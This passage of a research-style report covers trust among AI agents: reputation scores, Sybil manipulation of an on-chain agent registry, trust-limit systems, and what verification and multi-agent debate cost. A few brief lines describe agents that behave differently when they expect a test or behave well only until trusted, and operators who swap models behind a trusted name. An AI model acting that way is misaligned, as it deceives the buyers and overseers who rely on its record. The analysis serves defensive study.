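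The dues can be high. In an earlier example, a selling agent earned $5 per job and each job had a 99% chance of leading to another, so the threat of losing all future work deterred a $200 fraud. That threat no longer works if the agent can take a new name for free. Buyers would have to make every newcomer do its first 52 jobs for nothing to deter the same fraud, although agents do only 100 jobs on average. *Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, lists payment for names as one remedy. An entry fee of about $200 would also deter the fraud and would let newcomers earn from their first job, but it would keep out honest agents that expect little work.

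A reputation function turns a pattern of ratings into scores. It is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern and not on who the participants are, and nontrivial if it does not give everyone the same score. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved that no function with both properties can stop participants from gaining by creating extra identities. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) cites this theorem in its case against reputation for agents.

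To see why, suppose 100 agents rate one another, and agent A gets the highest score and agent Z a low one. Z opens 100 fake accounts and has them rate one another exactly as the real agents do. A symmetric function gives both groups the same scores, so the fake account that corresponds to A scores as high as the real A. Z can then do business through that account. The way around the theorem is to treat some participants differently from the start, as EigenTrust does with its initial group of trusted members.

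### Replaceable parts behind one name

Hu and colleagues argue that agents have a deeper problem than the ease of creating new names. An operator can keep an agent's name while replacing its language model, prompt, tools, memory or the software that runs it. The researchers compare this to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct personality states, and to courts' long disagreement about who is then responsible for what. Their argument rests on eight conditions that they consider necessary for reputation to work, and doesn't depend on the comparison.

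| Condition | Why agents may not meet it |
|---|---|
| The rated party persists | The name can outlast every part of the agent |
| Past behavior predicts future behavior | A new model or prompt can change behavior overnight |
| The same parties meet repeatedly | A different agent may be using the name next time |
| Both the agent and the community remember | An operator or attacker can erase or edit the agent's memory |
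| Others can observe behavior | An agent may behave differently when it expects a test |
| A bad reputation hurts | A penalty does not change the model's weights |
| A new identity is expensive | An operator can start a fresh copy in seconds |
| Others learn from the penalty | Agents in separate sessions don't see it |

An operator can exploit a reputation system by building up a good score with an expensive model and then switching to a cheap one, or by abandoning a name with a bad score and starting again. Hu and colleagues also warn that someone could clone a trusted agent, alter the clone and profit from its resemblance to the original. This risk seems smaller, because the clone has a new name and no score, so it could mislead only buyers who noticed the resemblance.

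Hu and colleagues use a thought experiment to consider whether agents feel a sanction. An agent that reads in its context that it has been punished may write an apology and promise to do better, but it loses the lesson when the context is reset. The earlier experiment with CARP partly supports this, since sellers stayed more honest only while a note about their lost reputation remained in memory. But it also shows that a penalty can influence a model that presumably feels nothing, as long as someone keeps the note in its memory.

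Hu and colleagues conclude that a score for an agent is systematically misleading rather than just imprecise, and gives buyers false confidence. They want rules that constrain an agent before it acts. Cryptographic records would tie the agent's name to its exact configuration, and any change to that configuration would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. Software would check each action against declared rules as it happens, and restrict or stop the agent if it broke them. For instance, the firm's payment agent could not pay an account not on the approved list, whatever the agent's record.

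Such rules can't fully replace a reputation. They can stop a translation agent from sending files to strangers, but a buyer can't use them to find out which of two translation agents is better. *Dissociative Identity* is also a conceptual paper and doesn't measure how fast agents' scores go out of date. Hu and colleagues leave open how small a change should count as a new configuration.

### What else a score could attach to

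The most obvious candidate to bear an agent's reputation is its operator. Companies have no feelings either, yet they have reputations. Hu and colleagues reply that corporate reputation ultimately rests on people, since shareholders lose money, executives may face prosecution and employees lose their jobs. The same is true of an agent with a known operator, who loses customers when the agent cheats. Hu and colleagues accept that holding operators responsible works for today's hosted services, but they expect it to fail as agents hire other agents through long chains, where the person blamed may have had little control, and to fail completely for agents with no owner.

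The reply is a good reason not to rely on operators everywhere, but a weaker reason to give up on scores, because a market can refuse agents that have no identifiable operator. Hu and colleagues also mention a legal proposal by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib for an "algorithmic corporation", run by AI systems but owned by people. It could hold property and be sued, so there would always be an owner with something to lose.

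A deposit works even if buyers don't know who operates the agent. If a seller forfeits $1,000 for each proven fraud and buyers can prove half of all frauds, the expected penalty is $500 per fraud, which deters any fraud that brings in less. Chishti and colleagues propose basing the deposit on the evidence about an agent, so an agent with few expert-checked security audits would have to deposit more for a security job than one with many. Hu and colleagues agree that large deposits could make fake identities unprofitable, but object that this is economic regulation rather than reputation, and that the agent can still change while keeping its name. The first objection is mostly about terminology. The second probably doesn't matter to a buyer who is compensated from the deposit, provided that the deposit covers the loss and someone can settle disputes fairly.

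A score could also belong to a fixed configuration, which is close to what Hu and colleagues recommend. Copying then helps, because a thousand copies with the same model, prompt and tools can build up evidence a thousand times as fast as one agent, and the resulting success rate describes all of them. But useful agents change all the time. Under the Beta rule, an agent with 98 good reports and 2 bad ones has a score of 97%. If correcting a typo in its prompt resets the record, the score falls to 50%. Keeping a tenth of the old evidence after each change would leave it at 90%, but the right fraction depends on how much such changes affect behavior, which one would have to measure. A memory that grows with every job would trigger a reset after every job. The configuration of a hosted model is also hard to verify from outside, for the reasons given in the discussion of proofs of inference.

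*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses a similar problem for permissions. If an agent that may spend $100 produces two successors and each inherits the permission, together they can spend $200. In the paper's protocol, every version has its own identity, tied to its configuration, its parent and a new serial number. When an agent splits, its successors divide what remains of the budget. Going back to an old version does not restore money already spent, and revoking a permission also revokes it for all descendants that depend on it. The protocol gave the intended answer in all 32 scripted test decisions, which confirms its logic but doesn't test it against determined attackers. The protocol also assumes that no important action can bypass the software that enforces it.

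Zhu and Wang do not discuss reputation, but their rule suggests treating an agent's success rate and its spending limit differently. If a copy has the same configuration as the original, it can share the original's success rate, because that rate is a prediction about how well the configuration works. It should not get a separate spending limit of the same size, since an operator could then multiply the money at risk by making more copies.

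A score can also be useful for prediction alone, as with the firm's two invoice readers. Hu and colleagues recognize this kind of reliance but consider it unsound for agents, because models change without notice and may behave well only until they have earned trust. Both problems are real, but the firm can still use last month's results to tell which reader needs more checks, unless something has changed since. Hu and colleagues argue that RepuNet, the system that raised cooperation among 20 agents, worked because its agents had stable identities and nobody tried to cheat. If so, the practical question is how far an open market can enforce those conditions.

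### An open registry in its first months

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on a blockchain, a public database that many computers maintain and anyone can write to for a small fee. It launched on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. One registry holds agents' names, another holds feedback about them, and a third is for independent checks of their work. Each name is a token that its owner can sell, so a buyer can get an agent's feedback along with its name.

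In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected everything users wrote to the first two registries until May 13. The third registry was not yet running.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
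| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

Most of the 173,473 registered agents seem to be placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a file describing the agent. On BNB Smart Chain, most agents had a valid file, but tens of thousands of them used the same one-line description of a trading agent. In their summary, Xiong and colleagues describe the 3% to 15% in the table as agents with a live service, but their classification only required the file to list a service, so the share that would respond may be lower. The registry has kept growing, and by October 2026 blockchain markets had more than 550,000 registered agents.

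Anyone except an agent's owner or authorized operator can rate it, and an owner can get around this rule by opening another wallet. The ratings have no common scale. Some are percentages, some are yes-or-no answers and some are revenues in dollars, and the registry's own summary function averages whatever the user selects. It accepts almost any number, so one rating can move an average anywhere. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring it down to zero. Limiting ratings to 100 would not help much. To raise an average from m to a target t, an attacker then needs

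n × (t − m) / (100 − t)

perfect ratings, rounded up, where n is the number of existing ratings. An agent with four ratings that average 85 needs two more to reach 90. Most agents have so few ratings that for the median agent, one is enough. This is why the costs in the last row of the table are so low: they are simply the fee for writing one rating to the blockchain.

The standard's designers expected others to build services that select reliable reviewers, and did not intend the plain average as a measure of trust. Few such services exist so far. The study therefore shows that the raw scores are unreliable, but a careful service might still extract something useful from them. There was also little money at stake. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median agent had received 70 cents in total.

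### How certain the Sybil count is

A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's currency before it can post a rating, and someone has to send that currency. Xiong and colleagues traced who first sent money to each reviewer, who first sent money to that sender, and so on back to a common source. They flagged reviewers who shared a source with other reviewers, including across blockchains, and ignored sources that were smart contracts.

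A shared funding source is a good clue to coordination but not proof, because when unrelated people withdraw money from the same cryptocurrency exchange, the exchange's wallet can be the first sender for all of them. Xiong and colleagues do not mention excluding exchange wallets and give no error rate for their method. They call the groups candidates for coordinated campaigns, which is the right way to read the percentages. The method can also miss fake reviewers, because an attacker can fund each wallet from a different source.

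The behavior of some groups is much stronger evidence of manipulation. On BNB Smart Chain, one source funded 20 reviewers who together wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, and 73% of these ratings were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and all but one of the wallets then became inactive. The headline count excludes smart contracts as funding sources, so it may have missed these 80 wallets. Such patterns are hard to explain innocently, so large-scale manipulation almost certainly took place. It is much less clear whether the true share of fake reviewers on Base is 90% or 60%.

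Evidence of payment may not reliably separate real customers from fake ones. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain came without any evidence of a payment or task, and on Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of payment that agents there usually accept. The few hundred ratings that did cite a payment were flagged as often as the rest, at 92.6%. Xiong and colleagues say this is because nobody verifies the claims, so a reviewer can write anything. Their data suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Of 669 ratings on Base that cited a payment number, 668 pointed to real payments into one shared escrow account, and most of these ratings came from flagged reviewers. Either some operators paid their own agents, or the method flagged real customers who got their first money from the same place.

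### Repairs

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry require and verify proof of a payment or a completed task for each rating. This would stop people from rating agents they have never used. However, a seller could still pay itself from a second wallet and lose only the platform's fee. If the fee is 1%, $100 of fake sales costs the seller $1.

They also suggest using a median instead of an average, since an attacker then needs about half of the ratings to control the result. This would protect an agent with many honest ratings from one absurd one, but it wouldn't help much where more than 90% of the feedback is suspect. They also recommend limiting the total influence of wallets with a common source, and requiring reviewers to put up a deposit that they lose if a dispute shows that they lied. An attacker can avoid the limit by using more sources. The deposit is harder to avoid,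 but someone must judge disputes about work done outside the blockchain.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much an agent can steal through a false reputation by replacing the reputation score with a network of trust limits. If agent A trusts B up to $10 and B trusts C up to $10, A can pay C up to $10. The money goes directly from A to C, and the limits only determine whether the system allows the payment. Each payment reserves its amount from every limit along the path, so two payments can't rely on the same $10. If the buyer is satisfied, the system releases the reservation and adds a direct limit from buyer to seller equal to the payment. If the buyer complains, the system permanently deducts the reserved amount from the limits along the path.

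If honest agents trust a group of attackers up to a total of $20, their unresolved payments to the group can never exceed $20, because every path from an honest buyer to an attacker crosses one of the links that make up that total. The attackers can create thousands of names and trust one another up to a million dollars, but every path from an honest buyer to those names still crosses the same links. In tests with up to 10,000 fake names, the money at risk stayed at the limit. Under a rule that raised spending in proportion to the number of good reviews, 10,000 names put 10,000 times as much at risk. The theory already covers the simple attacks used in these tests, so the results mainly confirm that the software works as intended.

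AgentValve gets around Cheng and Friedman's theorem by starting from a few participants that everyone must assume to be honest. A new seller can pay a nonrefundable fee to get a limit of the same amount from one of them. The fee resembles the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model, except that those dues take the form of poor treatment rather than money. A dishonest seller that pays $10 can take at most $10 at first. If it does one $10 job honestly, it gains another $10 of trust and could then take $20. The system therefore slows but does not stop an agent that builds trust in order to betray it.

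A dishonest buyer can also destroy trust between honest agents along the path by making a false complaint. But the buyer must first pay honest sellers to get into the honest part of the network. If paths can have at most ten links, the buyer can destroy at most $9 of this trust for each dollar it pays to honest sellers.

The protection also covers only the money at risk at any one time, so repeated frauds can add up to more. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the deadline for feedback, the system restores the limit and the seller can cheat again. The system also turns away many honest payments while the network is small. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 participants from about six months of Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments of up to about $12. Even with generous settings, only half went through, and 44 would have failed with any choice of path. In larger and denser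 simulated networks, nearly all payments succeeded. A common payment costs about 4 to 21 cents to authorize, which is reasonable for a $12 job but not for one worth a few cents.

AgentValve doesn't require the agent behind a name to stay the same or to be deterred by complaints. If an operator secretly switches to a worse model, AgentValve still limits the possible loss. In this respect it is the kind of rule set in advance that Hu and colleagues want, although it bases the limits on past conduct.

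### Evidence that would show reputation works in an open market

If a score measures something about an agent, two separate records of the same agent should roughly agree. Xiong and colleagues compared 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and found a correlation of only 0.05 between the two sets of ratings. This is a weak test, because nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain and the ratings on the two blockchains measure different things. Xiong and colleagues did not study whether highly rated agents did better work or whether false ratings led to losses.

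In a better test, researchers would pose as ordinary buyers. They would record each agent's score, buy jobs with answers they can check, and compare failure rates between agents with high and low scores at similar prices. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 5% and 10%, they would need about 430 jobs in each group, and more if a few operators ran most of the agents. They should also check whether the score predicts failures better than the name of the underlying model does, because if it doesn't, buyers could look up the model instead.

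Such a study could also test Hu and colleagues' main claim, that reputation cannot work for agents. If operators had to register every change to an agent's model, prompt or tools, researchers could measure how well a score from before a change predicts the agent's results after it. If scores still predicted well after most changes, that would count strongly against the claim. If they became useless after routine updates, the case for resetting them would be much stronger.

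Testing deterrence requires an experiment. A marketplace could show buyers the scores of some randomly chosen sellers and hide those of others, tell the sellers which group they are in, and compare how often each group cheats. It could also pay outside teams to try to profit from fake identities and publish what they earned after fees and lost deposits. The marketplace should track how long honest newcomers wait for their first paid job, since a market can easily keep out cheaters by keeping out everyone new. The jobs would have to be valuable enough to make fraud tempting, because honest behavior is weak evidence of deterrence in a market where a typical agent has earned 70 cents.

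## What checking costs and when it pays

When a firm adds a check to its payment agent, a second model has to read the invoice and produce a verdict, which takes computation and delays the payment. The check will also reject some correct orders, so an employee has to review them and the money may reach the supplier late.

Checking carries risks as well as financial costs. A checker needs evidence, so the firm may have to show its invoices and bank records to another company's model. Most checks also give someone new the power to do damage. The firm has to trust whoever runs the signing service in Ghosh's Proof-Carrying Messages, or the people who write the ratings in a reputation registry.

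### The break-even rule

Suppose 5% of payment orders are wrong and each wrong payment costs the firm $200. The expected loss is $10 per order. A $1 check that catches 60% of errors saves $6 of this, so the firm gains $5 per order. Errors remain in 2% of orders, for an expected loss of $4. A second check by a similar model might catch only 20% of the remaining errors, because similar models tend to miss the same errors. That would save only $0.80 per order, so the second check isn't worth another $1.

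This leaves out false rejections. With them, a check pays if

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × R

Here p is the share of orders that are wrong, d is the share of wrong orders that the check catches, and L is the loss from each wrong order. The price of the check is c, f is the share of correct orders it rejects, and R is the cost of each false rejection. If 95% of orders are correct, the check rejects 10% of those, and clearing each one takes $20 of an employee's time, false rejections cost 0.95 × 0.1 × $20, or $1.90 per order. That is almost twice the price of the check, but the firm still gains $3.10 per order.

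With these figures, the same check breaks even at an error rate of about 2.5%, so it would lose money on an agent that errs less often. For the firm's two invoice readers, checking would lose about $1.80 per invoice on the one that misreads 1% of invoices and gain about $9.20 per invoice on the one that misreads 10%.

The value of d for later checks is the hardest number to find, and it depends on how the checkers' errors overlap. In Han's example, the best number of checks was 15 under one assumption about the overlap and 5 under another.

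### What extra agents use

According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* puts a multi-agent system's token use at 3.75 times that of a single agent, the ratio of those two figures.

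The extra tokens can save time. Anthropic's system used a lead agent that started three to five workers at once, each able to use several tools in parallel. This cut the time for complex research by up to 90%. The system also outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research test. For example, it found the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, while the single agent searched one company after another and failed. However, the system had more tokens than the single agent, and Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web.

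In Google's comparison of agent arrangements, Kim and colleagues measured an overhead of 58% for independent workers, 263% for debate, 285% for a coordinator with workers and 515% for a coordinator plus peer contact. The paper describes these figures as extra messages in one place and extra tokens in another, so they are only a rough guide. One run of the planning game shows where the overhead can come from. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the item. A group assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the item. The first two jobs were unnecessary because the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory.

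The cost of a debate grows quickly with its size, because agents have to read one another's messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for the number of single answers that would use as many tokens as a debate among K agents over T rounds:

KT + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

The first term counts the answers the agents write. The second counts the messages they read after the first round, each weighted by r, the answer's share of the tokens in a single call. If r is 20%, five agents debating for three rounds use as many tokens as 23 single calls (15 + 40 × 0.2).

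### One agent with the same budget

A debate that outperforms a single answer may do so only because it uses 23 times as many tokens. A fair test of whether communication helps would compare the debate with a method that uses at least as many tokens, such as a vote among independent answers.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reexamined nine studies on this basis. Multi-agent systems beat a single answer in 123 comparisons for which the study also reported a vote or similar method of combining several independent answers. In 53 of these, the multi-agent system did not beat the combined answers. Across 474 comparisons with repeated sampling or a matched budget, multi-agent systems scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. The gap was 1.2 points where the study enforced a limit on some resource for both sides. Six of the nine studies were skeptical audits, so the average may understate how well multi-agent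 systems perform in general.

In a new experiment for the same paper, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, debated questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard test of academic knowledge. They answered 56.7% correctly and used about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote among 16 independent answers got 58.1% right with about 14,000 tokens. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the vote clearly used fewer tokens. The debaters all agreed on a wrong answer to 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

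In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) limited how many tokens models could use for thinking on questions that required combining several facts. With 500 thinking tokens, a single agent averaged 39.0%, a debate 38.0% and a chain of agents 37.6%. With 100 tokens, the debate beat the single agent by 37.0% to 29.0%, but this budget is too small for useful reasoning. At every larger budget, the single agent was best or statistically tied for best.

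Even with equal budgets, a comparison between a single agent and a group can be misleading. Tran and Kiela found that a single Gemini agent's visible thinking often used much less than its budget, while a group produced more because it made several calls. Asking the single agent to consider ambiguities and alternative interpretations before answering often raised its score.

Extra agents also seem to help less as the single agent gets better. Kim and colleagues estimate that the benefit disappears once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the single agent solved 52.2%, and the four multi-agent arrangements solved 44.4% to 51.1%. The threshold is only approximate, since their statistical model explains little more than a third of the variation in results.

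Tran and Kiela's theoretical case for a single agent rests on the data-processing inequality, which also limits what several reports on one document can add. Agents that hold different evidence can exceed this limit, but only if they share the evidence successfully. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's tests, five agents each saw part of the evidence about four candidates. After a debate, they chose the right candidate 18.2% of the time, worse than guessing. One agent with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens, compared with about 23,600 for the debate. Stronger models would probably share evidence better, but keeping private records apart can evidently greatly reduce accuracy.

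### When dividing the work pays

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) reports that automatically designed groups of agents often do little more than sample the same model repeatedly. According to Anchan and Sen's summary of the results, a vote among one model's answers beat six automated frameworks on almost every test, often at less than a tenth of the cost. However, experts designed a division of labor for calculations about many investors whose transactions appeared inside long price tables. With separate agents handling each investor, GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5, while the total cost rose only from $478 to $555.

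Anchan and Sen's model, from October 2026, accounts for both results. It compares the errors that come with a long context against the handoff tax described earlier, measuring both by the negative logarithm of the chance of success, which adds up across steps. In their illustrative ledger, each transaction lengthens a single agent's context and adds 0.002 to its loss on every later step. Each handoff adds a loss of 0.02. If a fresh agent takes over after every transaction in a ledger of L transactions, the shorter contexts avoid an average loss of 0.001L − 0.0015 per handoff, where the 0.0015 accounts for reading the summary. This exceeds 0.02 once L is above 21.5, so a single agent should handle ledgers of up to 21 transactions and a chain should handle longer ones.

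The chain does even better if it hands off less often. For long tasks, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h/a), where h is the loss from each handoff and a is the loss that each step adds to later ones. Here, that is √(0.04/0.002), or about 4.5. If longer contexts don't make an agent less accurate, a is zero and a single agent is best at any length.

In Anchan and Sen's real ledger test, the single agent's failure rate per transaction rose from 2.7% with less than 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with more than 36,000. From measurements like these, they predicted that a chain of agents with five steps each would start to outperform a single agent at about ten transactions. At 20 transactions, the chain got the final balance right 64% of the time, compared with 49% for the single agent. At 100 transactions, the chain succeeded 10% of the time and the single agent never did. They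 tested nothing shorter than 20 transactions, so the predicted crossover is untested.

The chain also read much less than the single agent. At 100 transactions, the chain processed 0.2 million input tokens per ledger, while the single agent processed 2 million because it reread its history at every step. Both wrote about 10,000 tokens. At 20 transactions, the chain wrote twice as much as the single agent, and about half of the chain's output was handoff notes.

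A verifier at each handoff can make dividing the work more attractive, but it takes tokens that the agent could have used for its own work. Suppose a fresh agent fails on 3% of steps with the full budget, but on 4% if part of the budget goes to a verifier and a retry. The verifier misses every failure whose cause it shares and catches 80% of the rest. If it shares the cause of a quarter of the failures, it catches 60% overall, and 1.7% of steps are still wrong after the retry. If it shares the cause of three quarters, 3.2% are still wrong, which is worse than the 3% without a verifier.

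In the illustrative ledger, a verifier that caught 60% of errors without reducing the agent's budget would lower the crossover from 22 transactions to 16. The model assumes that verifiers never spoil correct work. Anchan and Sen also suggest that a verifier with a fresh context shares fewer errors with the agent than a self-check does, but they have not tested this.

### Checking only the riskiest steps

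*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu et al., 2025) found that verifying a single output could cost up to 53.2 times as much as producing it and take up to 28.9 times as long. The more expensive methods were not always more accurate, and some checks made results worse. Checking every step of a long task this way would rarely be worth the money and time.

Sherlock planted errors in more than 100 workflows and measured how often the final answer changed, to find out which steps most need a check. Errors in the last step did the most harm, since no later step could correct them. Errors in the first step came next, because a misread instruction affects everything after it. Among the middle steps, those that combined many inputs were the most vulnerable. Sherlock therefore checks the last step, then the first, then the steps with the most inputs, until it reaches its budget. A small trained model chooses the type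 of verifier for each step by weighing the likely gain in accuracy against the cost.

Sherlock also starts the next steps while a check is still running, and discards their results if the check changes the earlier output. This is often worthwhile because many verifiers left 60% to 80% or more of outputs unchanged. If the chance of a change is 20% and the later steps cost 10 cents, starting them early wastes 2 cents on average. The firm could safely draft a payment order before the check finishes, but not make the payment itself.

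Sherlock raised accuracy by an average of 18.3% on three benchmarks compared with no checks. Its checks cost 26.0% less than those of a method that searches for good workflows by trial and error. Starting later steps early cut the average time to a verified answer by 22% to 49%. The agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, so the gains may be smaller for models that make fewer mistakes.

### When the checking tool may be broken

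A well-placed check is of little use if it has stopped working, as can happen when a test program depends on the same broken tool as the agent it tests. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) analyzes a simplified model of this problem. A shared tool is either healthy or degraded. The operator can't see which, but estimates the probability from a noisy warning signal. At each step, the operator can skip the check, run a cheap test that works badly when the tool is degraded, use an independent reviewer at a higher cost, or use repeated sampling, which costs the most.

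A better check is worth its extra price if

extra price ≤ L × (1 − g) × μ × extra share of errors caught

Here L is again the loss from an error, μ is the chance that the work already contains an error when it arrives, and g is the chance that the current step adds a new one. In this model, a check can catch only errors from earlier steps. The factor 1 − g is included because catching an old error doesn't help if the current step then adds a new one.

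Suppose an error costs $200, μ is 5% and g is 2%. The test costs $1 and catches 70% of incoming errors when the tool is healthy, but only 10% when it is degraded. The reviewer costs $3 and catches 60% in either case. If these are the only checks available, the firm should use the test until it thinks the chance that the tool is degraded is above 51%, and then switch to the reviewer. If the reviewer cost $7, it would never be worth using, because it saves only $5.88. At that price, a firm that knew the tool was degraded would do best to use neither check, because the $1 test would save only $0.98. In practice the firm would repair the tool, but the model doesn't include that option.

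Anand and Singh tested these rules only on simulated data that fit their assumptions. Adjusting the checks did no better than a fixed mix with the same spending when the signal was uninformative or when one check was best in both states. The single switch from test to reviewer may also fail if a degraded tool makes agents produce more new errors. The model assumes that today's check does not affect later errors, which is often false in a chain of agents. Zheng and colleagues' controller, which also chooses among checks when data may be out of date, provides more direct evidence because it used real models.

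### What each remedy costs per message

The table compares the three remedies, with checks by models and by programs in separate rows. The figures come from different systems, so they show only rough orders of magnitude.

| Remedy | Cost per message | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Another model checks the work | At least one more model call, and up to 53 times the original cost in Sherlock's tests | An error passes or correct work stops |
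| A program checks the work | Usually very little computation, once someone has written the rules | Errors that the rules don't cover always pass |
| Signed record | In Ghosh's protocol, about 5 kilobytes, a millisecond to check and a second's wait | The receiver relies on a forged or outdated record |
| Reputation score | Almost nothing to look up, but 4 to 21 cents to authorize a payment in AgentValve | The firm stops checking an agent that it should check |

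The figures for signed records leave out cryptographic proof of which model ran, which would add far more to the cost. Without that proof, the fixed costs probably matter more than the cost per message. If the firm pays 12,000 invoices a year and spends $12,000 on staff time for the signing service, the staff time costs $1 per invoice, as much as the model check in the first example. For a marketplace with 12 million invoices and the same staff costs, it would be a tenth of a cent per invoice.

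The possible losses also differ in size. A mistaken verdict from a second model affects one order, although the model may repeat the mistake on similar orders. A thief with the signing key could forge records for all 12,000 invoices. An inflated reputation score causes losses more slowly, and the firm may take a long time to notice them because it checks trusted agents less often. The firm can limit losses from forged records and inflated scores by checking a random sample of all payments against the bank's records, regardless of signatures or scores. Checking 2% of the invoices at $1 each would cost $240 a year.
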